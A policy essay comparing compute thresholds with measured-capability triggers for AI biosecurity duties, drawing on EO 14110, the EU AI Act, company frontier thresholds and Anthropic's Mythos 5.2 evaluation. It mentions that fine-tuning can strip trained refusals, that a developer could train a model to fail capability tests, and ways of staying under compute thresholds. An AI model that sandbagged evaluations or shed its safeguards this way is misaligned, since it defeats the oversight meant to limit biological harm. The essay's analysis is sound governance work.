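# Capability-based triggers for biological misuse duties as an alternative to compute thresholds

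## How laws decide which AI models carry biosecurity duties

Biological misuse duties legally require developers of artificial intelligence (AI) models to test for, report or guard against the use of a model to cause biological harm. They exist because a capable model might help someone make or release a dangerous pathogen. Few models could plausibly do this, so the law needs a trigger, which is a fact about the model or its developer that makes the duties apply. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train the model. Some critics would rather attach the duties to what a model can do, and others to the size of the company or to the laboratory supplies an attacker would need.

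A startup about to release a language model needs to know whether the duties apply. If the trigger is compute, an engineer can work out the answer in a minute from two numbers in the training records. If the trigger is revenue, the company's accountant already has the figure. If the trigger is biological capability, somebody has to test the model, and a company that built it to summarise contracts may employ nobody who knows which biological questions to ask.

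A law may impose any combination of four kinds of duty: testing, reporting, safeguards and security. Testing means running dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do, or help people do, something that could cause serious harm. A common method is red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from the model. Reporting means telling a public authority that the model exists, or soon will, and what the tests found. Safeguards are measures such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Security means protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards.

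Some biosecurity duties are much more burdensome than others, so whether a trigger is suitable depends on which duties it imposes. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) divide the drafting of such a law into five linked choices: the risk to counter, the models that could pose it, a metric that identifies those models, a threshold value for the metric, and the requirements for models above that threshold. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that a crude metric should trigger only light, provisional requirements, while a metric closer to the actual risk can trigger heavier ones.

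### Counting training compute

A language model contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the model text as tokens (words or parts of words), compares its predictions with the real text, and adjusts the parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in this process, usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed rather than the total number of operations it performs.

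For language models the standard estimate is short:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token of training. Making a prediction takes two, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four. The US Department of Commerce also counted a multiplication and its addition as two operations in a draft rule in the Federal Register (2024). The formula leaves out some smaller terms, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training runs, publishes layer-by-layer formulas for a closer count.

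Suppose the startup's model has 7 billion parameters and the company trained it on 15 trillion tokens. Then

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The best-known legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, some 160 times higher. To reach it, a developer would need something like one trillion active parameters and about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (17 × 10^12) = 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP.

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and only those parameters add to the computation.

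Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing time for a 10^26 run would cost about $70 million, using what they call a rather optimistic rental price for chips. At the same rate, the 7-billion-parameter run would cost around $440,000. Neither figure includes salaries or failed experiments.

A developer can also count operations from the hardware used, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. In Heim and Koessler's example, one Nvidia A100 processor performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. The startup's run would need about 3,300 of these processors for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely run at their rated speed. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models includes both this method and the one based on the model's architecture.

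Deciding which computation to count is harder. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method. They would count only pre-training, the long initial run on bulk data, and exclude the later fine-tuning that makes the model a usable product. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and the most they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Developers now use much more compute after the initial run, so those percentages are out of date. Whether fine-tuning counts makes no difference to the startup, whose model is far below the threshold, but it could decide whether a company's model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP is over it.

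Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", raises a different problem. Policies typically count only the compute from the student's own training run, as Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out, although the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn. In one early case, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. If the startup had distilled its 7-billion-parameter model from a teacher trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, a rule that added the teacher's compute would put the small model over the threshold too. The two numbers in the training records therefore give a quick answer only once the law has settled whether the teacher's compute counts.

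### Two kinds of model, four kinds of threshold

The startup's model is a general-purpose model, which is usually a large language model and is trained on broad data for many tasks. The European Commission's working test for this category is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, images or video. A 7-billion-parameter chatbot trained on 15 trillion tokens easily passes, but in Europe, as elsewhere, the heavier duties start at much higher levels of compute.

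A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict or design molecules, proteins or genomes. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a well-known related model. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, wrote that a chatbot might give novices knowledge that experts already have, while some biological tools might advance the scientific frontier and make worse attacks possible. He thought novices were unlikely to get much from the biological tools directly, since using them requires skill in both biology and programming. But he expected that general-purpose systems might one day operate the tools for novices, which would start to blur the distinction between the two risks.

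A compute threshold is a trigger set at a stated amount of training compute. It is the simplest trigger to apply, but compute is a proxy for the capabilities lawmakers care about. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, the large AI companies' industry association, treats compute thresholds as a stopgap and favors thresholds based more directly on capability once the methods mature.

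A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. Companies already use capability thresholds in their voluntary safety policies. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, most of these policies use some version of a test for whether the model significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them. The field calls this added help uplift. Each company decides for itself how much uplift counts as "significant".

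Risk thresholds set an unacceptable likelihood and severity of harm. Risk is the right thing to measure, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. Size thresholds are based on the developer's revenue or research spending rather than on the model, and some American state laws now rely partly on them.

### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and which was published in the Federal Register, was the first prominent attempt to combine these ideas. Its definition of the models of concern was quite different from its test for who had to report.

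Section 3(k) of the order defined a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model had to be trained on broad data, apply across a wide range of contexts and contain "at least tens of billions of parameters". It also had to show high performance, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make, obtain or use biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

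A developer could not escape the definition by adding safeguards. In expert notes on the order from CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, Paul Scharre explained the concern that a model costing tens of millions of dollars to train can be modified for a few hundred dollars, and that the modification can remove its trained refusals.

Most of this definition is a capability trigger, but it also sets a minimum parameter count. The startup's 7-billion-parameter model would therefore fall outside the definition, no matter how capable it was in biology.

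The duties in section 4.2(a) were mainly to report. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require developers to disclose their current and planned training, who held the model weights, how the training and weights were protected against theft, and the results of red-team tests. Until the government issued testing guidance, developers also had to disclose the results of any red-teaming they had done on whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to acquire biological weapons. As Heim and Koessler observe, the order did not oblige companies to run the tests or install the security, although a company with nothing to report would have looked irresponsible.

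Section 4.2(b) then set out who had to report, without using capability as a criterion. The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for covered models and keep them up to date. In the meantime, the reporting requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data. One practical advantage of using compute was that the duty began while a training run was still being planned, before there was a model to test.

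The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, but Section 4.2(b) does not explain why. The usual explanation, given in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's post *Risky Business*, is that a specialised tool has a narrower job and narrower data, so it needs less compute to become highly capable. Heim and Koessler put the difference in compute at roughly a hundredfold and were unsure whether compute thresholds made sense for such tools.

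The startup's run used 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP on ordinary text, far below the general threshold. If the company had spent the same compute on protein sequences, it would have used about six times the biological threshold. Read literally, that threshold applied to "any model", so the company would have had to report even though a model with 7 billion parameters did not meet the order's own definition.

Few developers were ever in that position. Heim and Koessler knew of one model whose estimated training compute was above the biological threshold. Halstead mentioned one model in the body of his post and three in the appendix: xTrimoPGLM-100B, ESM3 and Galactica. Galactica is an odd inclusion because Meta trained it mostly on scientific papers, and that lower threshold applied only to models trained primarily on biological sequences. Although the threshold was a number, someone still had to decide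 what "primarily" meant.

Commerce surveyed the companies it had identified in January 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. The Federal Register proposal repeated the capability-based definition in its preamble but attached the duty to any training run above 10^26 operations and to large computing clusters. Companies would have sent a notice every quarter covering their plans for the next six months, and then had 30 days to answer the department's questions. Commerce left biological models for a separate survey. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year. The general threshold was therefore unlikely to affect startups, and it would have given the government no information about small models.

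President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The general threshold is hard to assess because the first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, came out the month after the order was revoked. Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, so the threshold, which covered almost no models in 2024, would soon have covered a fair number.

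Compute thresholds remained in use after the order ended. California's legislature had used one in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the EU AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations. US federal policy has meanwhile moved towards selecting models by capability, though for cyber risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026. This order directs agencies to identify "covered frontier models" with a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities, and invites developers to submit those models for review before release. The scheme is voluntary, and agencies do not select models by biological capability.

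### Where the positions divide

Supporters of compute thresholds want the duties to start at a set amount of training compute, with closer scrutiny of models above it. Supporters of a capability trigger would base the duties on measured biological capability, so a small model could carry them and a large harmless one might not. Others would base the duties on the developer's size, or would place controls on the physical steps of biology, such as at the firms that make DNA to order. Executive Order 14110 also took up part of this last idea, with a framework to encourage those firms to screen what their customers buy.

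The disagreement is about how well training compute predicts hazardous biological capability, whether capability tests are reliable enough to base a legal duty on, whether a developer could tell before release that the law covered its model, and what the testing would cost a startup or an academic group.

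## The case for training compute as the trigger

Defenders of compute thresholds accept that computing power is only a rough guide to danger. They prefer it because a developer can know the figure early and cheaply, and because it spares companies that could not pay for testing. Heim and Koessler first made this case in full in 2024. The AI policy publication Transformer took it up later that year in *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, after Governor Gavin Newsom of California had asked whether regulation should be based on a system's actual risks instead of the amount of computation used to develop it.

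Compute thresholds rely on scaling laws, the regular pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as more compute is used to train it. Models with lower error tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to pose greater risk. Each of these links is loose, so Heim and Koessler call compute only a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Transformer also argued that a regulator who tests the largest models should catch a dangerous new ability when it first appears, because the most capable language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. The argument covered "anticipated" risks, meaning abilities that models lacked in 2024 but might soon acquire, such as giving an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The article explicitly left out what to do once the same ability reaches smaller models. That is a large omission, because small capable models are the main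 reason anyone wants a capability trigger.

### What a startup gets from it

A startup that knows its training compute in advance can budget for the legal duties, or shrink the run to stay below the threshold, before it pays for any training. It can also tell investors whether the model will cross the threshold. A capability test needs a model to test, so the startup gets the result only after it has spent investors' money on training. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the European Commission, Erben, Negele and colleagues including Heim (2025) proposed that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to the main training run. They also wanted clearer guidance on how sure a developer must be that it will cross the threshold.

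Calculating training compute takes almost no extra work. Developers in Europe will have to track compute anyway to work out their energy consumption, according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily track the exact compute they use, but small developers rarely need the exact figure. If the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model had underestimated its compute by a factor of ten, the true figure would still be only about a sixteenth of 10^26 FLOP. Only a company close to that threshold needs careful records, and it can afford to keep them because it has already spent tens of millions of dollars on computing.

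Outsiders can also check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and can report this without seeing the customer's code or data. Governments have made little use of this so far. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that all three jurisdictions it compares rely on developers' own reports and have no independent technical means of checking them. This doesn't hurt an honest startup, which can use its cloud bill to show that it used little compute. At Heim and Koessler's rental price, $440,000 buys far fewer than 10^26 operations.

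Supporters of compute thresholds also consider them hard to evade. With a fixed training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model. A developer who wants to fail a capability test, by contrast, might train the model to do badly on that test while keeping the underlying skill. But this advantage holds only for developers who train from scratch. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four techniques, collected by Pistillo and Villalobos, for reaching frontier capabilities below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing components of other models, expanding a model, and spending more compute when the model answers questions. A startup that builds on somebody else's open-weight model is already doing something like the first, without intending to evade the law.

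The last advantage is that compute tracks training cost. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run at 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million and a run at 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold leaves out developers who could not pay for testing. Supporters of SB 1047 stressed this point, promising on their campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, that the "vast majority of startups" would not be covered. They reasoned that the bill applied to models above 10^26 FLOP that also cost more than $100 million to train.

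The dollar condition matters because a fixed compute threshold protects small developers less each year. Heim and Koessler report that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. On that trend, their $70 million run would cost around $35 million in 2026 and $9 million in 2030. A run at Europe's 10^25 threshold would cost about $3.5 million in 2026, which a well-funded startup can raise.

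Heim and Koessler set compute beside capability evaluations in what they call a first-pass ranking. The entries are their own judgements.

| Property | Training compute | Capability evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | Low to medium |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No |
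| Externally verifiable | High | Medium |
| Correlation with developer's costs | High | Medium to high |

Capability evaluations come out ahead on one row only, but that row is the reason for having the law.

### A filter that comes before the tests

Heim and Koessler would use training compute as a first filter, to show the government which potentially risky models companies are building and to make those companies find out what the models can do. Evaluations and risk assessments, not compute, would then determine which safeguards a model needs. Some precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft, could start on compute alone, provided the developer may drop them if the model turns out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment only after a contaminant's concentration passes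 a set level.

The EU AI Act comes fairly close to this design. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm, but the developer may present evidence that the model does not. That right could be very valuable to a startup just over the threshold, though the startup would have to pay for the evidence.

When compute is used only as a filter, much of the disagreement with supporters of a capability trigger disappears. They object that compute is a poor measure of danger, and Heim and Koessler largely agree. Both sides want the heavy duties to depend on what a model can do. Heim and Koessler call the debate over which threshold is better "misguided" because they see capability thresholds as a supplement to compute thresholds.

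The two approaches still differ on which models must be tested. A compute filter would exempt the startup's small model, however good it is at biology. Heim and Koessler concede that some low-compute models could pose significant risks, and expect other laws to deal with part of the problem. Transformer objects that without a filter, every new model would need a slow and expensive evaluation, which would kill many startups and waste thousands of tests on harmless models. This assumes that a capability law would require the full evaluation every time, and a law that began with a cheap screening test would cost less. But some rule still has to select the models, and other measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release.

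### Reasoning models

Since late 2024, developers have released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This uses inference compute, the computation spent running a model after training. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing regime attaches a duty to inference compute. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) argued that enough inference compute could make a model below the training-compute threshold as powerful as the models above it. OpenAI had demonstrated its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model used.

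Heim and Koessler had allowed for a milder version of this. They cited estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators set the threshold about ten times lower to account for them. They doubted that such improvements would let a model skip several generations. Heim later made a similar argument in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, a conversation about export controls on chips. He described inference scaling as a new paradigm that coexists with the old one, and noted that larger models tend to be better at reasoning step by step.

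*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides the fullest data in defence of training compute thresholds. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it on a fellowship with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development based on compute limits, so he had some reason to hope that the limits work. He compared models' benchmark scores with the number of tokens they used to reach them. In every half-year he examined, scores levelled off as token use increased. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given inference budget.

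He also estimated how much inference it takes to make up for less training. On GPQA-diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with around 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to match what models trained with 10^25 achieved with 111,300. He estimates that offsetting a tenfold reduction in training compute takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, although those two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. Either way, a determined user can run that much extra inference for a few important questions. His results make it unlikely that a small model could overtake frontier models by using more inference, but a threshold could still be wrong by a factor of ten. None of the benchmarks he names measures biological misuse.

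Transformer proposes counting the other compute as well. This works for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the developer rewards successful answers, because that stage ends before release. A recital in the EU AI Act already includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data in the total. Inference compute is much harder to count because it depends on what users do after release, and the developer of an open-weight model never sees it.

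Ord suggested instead that the law could cover models above 10^26 FLOP, and also models above a lower figure, such as 10^24, if their developers had trained them to benefit from heavy inference. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a 10^24 run costs about $700,000. The startup would cross that line if it trained a 12-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion one on the same data. This change would keep the threshold workable but give up the exemption for small companies, which was one of the best reasons for having a threshold.

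The second problem, which Ruiloba Portilla found harder to dismiss, is that a developer can have a model reason at length once, then train a new model of similar size on the answers. The cost of running a standard set of benchmarks at a given level of performance has fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, so such training data are becoming very cheap. He could not observe whether companies are repeating this cycle. Counting the compute used to produce synthetic data would help where the developer generated the data itself, but a startup that downloaded the data may not know how much compute that took.

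### Hidden runs and old numbers

A developer might also avoid the threshold by spreading training over many sites and reporting only part of it, or none. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that reinforcement learning is easier to spread out this way than ordinary training, because the machines need to exchange updates less often. Transformer argues that the worry is misplaced, because a company willing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model is unlikely to lie brazenly to the government when it has a good chance of getting caught. This argument about motives seems right for a well-known company at a threshold of 10^26. It gets weaker as the threshold falls, since more developers can afford the run and fewer people need to know about it.

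The other complaint is that the thresholds go out of date. The EU's 10^25 reflects the technology of 2023, while Heim and Koessler estimated that the compute used in large training runs was growing about fourfold a year. They propose letting a regulator update the figure, and Article 51 of the *AI Act* requires the European Commission to amend its threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has been slow to do so. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* reported that a review of the compute threshold was among the year's priorities. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of models were about to pass the limit.

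A regulator willing to change the threshold would still have to decide whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can reach the same capability with less compute, but also a reason to raise it, because they bring more startups and academics within reach of it. Heim and Koessler recognise this dilemma but do not resolve it. They mention a threshold that moves automatically, such as a tenth of the largest training run so far. That would keep the law focused on frontier companies, but the threshold would rise even as small models became more capable.

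Another possible measure is "effective compute", which adds to a model's training compute the extra computation that older methods would have needed to match it. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure it, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

### Biological design tools

Most of this defence does not apply to biological design tools. A developer can count the training operations just as early and easily, but Heim and Koessler found little research on whether more compute makes these tools more capable, and thought that data quality mattered much more than it does for general-purpose models. They were more open to a compute threshold for language models trained on biological sequences, such as ESM3, though they said the evidence there was also thin.

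The tools are also cheap to train. At the prices used above, a run at Executive Order 14110's biological threshold of 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000. A university laboratory could afford that, so the threshold does not separate large companies from small groups. A run of that size would also not be hard to hide, since it needs only about 50 A100 processors running at their rated speed for ten or eleven weeks. Transformer's reply about hidden training depends on runs that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

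Ruiloba Portilla's evidence does not support the replies about reasoning models here either, because it comes from general-purpose models answering questions and writing code. A regulator could still revise the 10^23 figure, but without an established relation between compute and capability, it would have little basis for choosing a new one except the number of laboratories it was prepared to supervise.

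## The case for measured biological capability as the trigger

The argument for a capability trigger has three steps:

1. A model adds to biological risk only if it helps someone do harm that they could not have done without it, or not as easily.
2. Training compute is a long way from that help, since an attacker may or may not get much out of what a larger model knows about biology.
3. The duties should therefore depend on the help itself, which testers can try to measure, whoever built the model and however little the training cost.

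Heim and Koessler would accept the first two steps. Whether the third follows depends on how good the tests are, because compute, though a crude proxy, may still be the best trigger available if nobody can measure biological capability well enough.

*Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), published by the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), a US non-profit, applies a version of this argument to biological design tools. Rivera warned that a specialised tool can be highly capable with little training compute. Executive Order 14110's biological threshold would have covered AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, but missed RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins and could arguably do more harm. Governor Newsom had made a similar complaint about small models when he vetoed SB 1047.

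A capability trigger would also avoid the dilemma over whether to raise or lower a compute threshold as algorithms improve. If developers learn to build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, a rule based on a model's ability to help novices make biological weapons would still cover it. The rule would not apply to a very large model that turned out to be useless for biology.

Capability is still only one part of risk. An attacker also needs materials, equipment, practice and the wish to do harm, which a test of the model doesn't measure. The Frontier Model Forum therefore describes capability thresholds as a compromise between compute and risk.

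### Choosing the capabilities

In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, a paper led from Johns Hopkins University, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) proposed a trigger based on whether a model substantially simplifies, speeds up or enables biological work that could cause a new pandemic in people, a comparable outbreak among animals or plants, or other widespread environmental harm. This is much narrower than a legal trigger based on being good at biology, which would be unworkable because it would cover every model that helps students revise.

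In early studies, researchers mostly asked whether chatbots helped people plan a biological attack. Pannu and colleagues thought that question was ambiguous, too narrow and hard to apply to anything other than a language model. Their own question leaves out the user's intentions, so it also covers a well-meaning scientist who might cause an outbreak by accident. It doesn't cover a model that helps someone poison a single person, which other laws would have to address.

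To decide which capabilities matter, Pannu and colleagues drew on decades of experience with dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. In 2018 a US National Academies panel had listed the bottlenecks to re-creating known pathogens, making existing ones more dangerous and creating new ones. Pannu and colleagues matched these bottlenecks with the AI developments that might ease them. This is a sensible way to choose, because a capability matters most when it removes an obstacle that has been stopping people. The matches included language models that help with laboratory problems as well as models trained on genomes, so a regulator could use the same method for both.

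Rivera uses the term "capabilities of concern" for abilities that should bring extra review. The white paper's examples come from the National Academies' 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, and include inferring from genetic data how harmful or transmissible a pathogen is and generating the genomes of new viruses that can replicate. Rivera says the list is incomplete and needs more rigorous analysis.

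These examples describe what a tool can produce, whereas the usual threshold for chatbots describes what a novice can achieve with a chatbot's help. Rivera wanted tests of biological tools that resemble uplift studies, such as checking whether a tool would enable a non-expert to design a hazardous molecule. Testers could also measure how well a tool performs on harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. But the tools' inputs and outputs vary so much that one set of tests is unlikely to suit them all.

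A law would also have to specify which version of a model to test. The developers of Evo, an open-weight model trained on genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (which include animals and plants) from its training data. Within a few weeks, Pannu and colleagues report, other scientists had fine-tuned the model on such viruses. A test of Evo as released would have missed whatever the fine-tuning added. Executive Order 14110 tried to address this by covering models that somebody could easily modify to become dangerous. A tester applying that wording to an open-weight model would have to attempt the modification, which is more work than asking the model questions.

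### What the EBRC paper proposes

Rivera would begin by working out how someone might use a biological design tool to cause harm. Government and outside experts would then identify the capabilities needed, set a threshold for each and develop tests with numerical results. The definitions would enter policy or regulation only after that.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US Commerce Department that tests advanced models, would do much of this work. It would bring together companies, academics and biosecurity specialists, and update the list of capabilities as the field changed. Because CAISI may lack some of the biological expertise, Rivera wants it to work with a central biosecurity agency, if Congress creates one, or with the departments of Energy, Defense, or Health and Human Services.

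The duties would depend on who paid for the model. For private developers, Rivera says the Commerce Department "could" require extra reporting and testing by CAISI before release. The paper is firmer about federally funded research, where it formally recommends that the White House science office write a narrow definition of the computer-based pathogen research that needs additional review. The existing policy, from 2024, gives only voluntary guidance on such work. Under the proposal, a university would have to review the risks and benefits before receiving the grant, write a risk-reduction plan that covered cybersecurity, and test the model for capabilities of concern before releasing it.

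The funding rule looks easier to operate. A scientist applying for a grant must explain the model's purpose, so a reviewer can spot a worrying project before training begins. This removes part of the timing advantage of compute thresholds. But the startup with the 7-billion-parameter model never applies for a grant, so this review would miss it. Rivera would apply the private duties to models with "potential" capabilities of concern, so somebody has to guess what a model can do before deciding whether to test it.

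Rivera was cautious about which duties the trigger should impose. Many biosecurity experts favour managed access, in which people use a tool through the developer's servers and cannot download it. Rivera thought this was the wrong control for the tools of 2025, because nobody had established which ones were dangerous and academic groups could not afford the servers. The proposed duties are mostly to report, test and review. They would take time to introduce because the definitions and tests have to come first, whereas a government could apply a compute threshold almost immediately.

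### Agreeing on the response in advance

The National Academies' 2025 report took an "if-then" approach, which pairs each development worth watching for with the response it should prompt. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Raj Panjabi (2026) calls for something similar for AI and explains the idea with a case from 2023, when H5N1 bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in a Cambodian village.

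The national security adviser asked whether to brief President Biden at once. Panjabi's team had already agreed to treat sustained transmission between people as the sign to act. They compared data from nearby emergency rooms with earlier years, found no unusual rise in cases, and advised waiting. Without an agreed sign, they might have dismissed a real emergency or committed billions of dollars to a false alarm.

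Panjabi proposes three pairs for AI and biology:

- Someone without advanced biological training uses AI to overcome experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. The action is for independent evaluators to red-team models before release, instead of relying on what companies choose to disclose.
- Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs one through an automated laboratory. The action is to build watermarking and tracing into biological design tools.
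- Proof emerges that AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience needed for dangerous biological work. The action is to expand screening at DNA suppliers, at laboratories that customers operate remotely, and for the benchtop machines that make DNA.

Panjabi deliberately leaves out the case of a chatbot answering a dangerous question. Anthropic had recently disclosed five cases of biological misuse of its models and had banned the accounts. One case involved a researcher studying how H5N1 adapts to mammals. Panjabi thought the disclosure left out the most useful information, which was what the model could and could not help the researcher do.

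His pairs are useful for a government deciding when to tighten the rules for everyone. They are less useful to a startup that wants to know whether its own model is covered, because the first and third concern what people manage to do with AI in general. Panjabi also doesn't say clearly whether each action should wait for its trigger, and testing and watermarking would work better without waiting. Independent testing is one of the best ways to find out whether AI helps untrained people in the laboratory, so a government that waited for this evidence before requiring tests might wait a long time. Watermarking would come too late for tools that people had already downloaded.

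### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* describes how the company chooses which dangerous capabilities to track, defines levels at which the risk of severe harm rises meaningfully, and tests its models against those levels. Other companies do much the same, and most of their biological thresholds are based on whether a model gives significant uplift to people with limited expertise.

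The details differ in the wording that the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025. Several companies apply one threshold to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together.

| Company | Who gets the help | Compared with | What the help allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A person who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools | Reliably producing and deploying a CBRN weapon |
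| Anthropic (CBRN-3) | People with a basic science or technology background | Online resources of 2023 | Obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons |
| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | Not stated | A substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties |
| OpenAI (High) | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Creating known biological or chemical threats |

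The choice of baseline can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the startup's model gives novices the same help as an open-weight model released the year before. It adds nothing to what is available today, so it stays below the threshold on a current baseline, but it might be well above it if compared with the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what models can do, since each release looks only slightly better than the last, but that a fixed one may become too rigid. A capability trigger therefore goes out of date, as a compute threshold does, but for a different reason.

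Some companies also have a level that covers help to experts. OpenAI's "Critical" level covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or that can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. Microsoft has three levels, and even the lowest covers some assistance to a person with a relevant PhD. A law that adopted only the shared core would miss a model that helped beginners little but trained biologists a lot.

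In July 2025, OpenAI applied its High level in biology for the first time, as a precaution. A company can do this because it is imposing safeguards only on itself. If a statute covered models that "can" give novices meaningful help, a regulator might have to prove that a particular model could. To allow for precaution, the statute would have to cover models whose developers cannot rule out the capability, which would include many more models.

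Anthropic has since replaced the threshold in the table with CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which concerns novel ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a further change to the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic made its latest determination in November 2026, deciding that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not reached CB-2. thezvi quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the model's safety documentation. Teams used the model on research scenarios, including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Of the 16 participants in that scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, an earlier Anthropic model.

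Other results pointed the other way. No submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to exaggerate how new its ideas were. The commentary agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that such decisions come down to "vibes", and asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. That is a fair question even for a voluntary policy, and every developer would ask it if a fine depended on the answer.

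Anthropic applies strict safeguards even though the model is below CB-2. It offers the same underlying model in two versions, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Fable 5.2, the widely available version, has filters that block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. Organisations can apply for access to the other version, Mythos, through a life sciences verification programme.

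The company can adjust these filters quickly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks on an earlier version by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology. A regulator would probably have taken much longer to change filters written into a rule.

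The disadvantage is that a company also polices itself. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an 11-month lapse that Anthropic disclosed in the August report, where it also downgraded its February verdict. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this. But voluntary thresholds depend on that kind of honesty, and they don't apply to a small developer that has never written a safety policy.

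### OpenAI's request for a law

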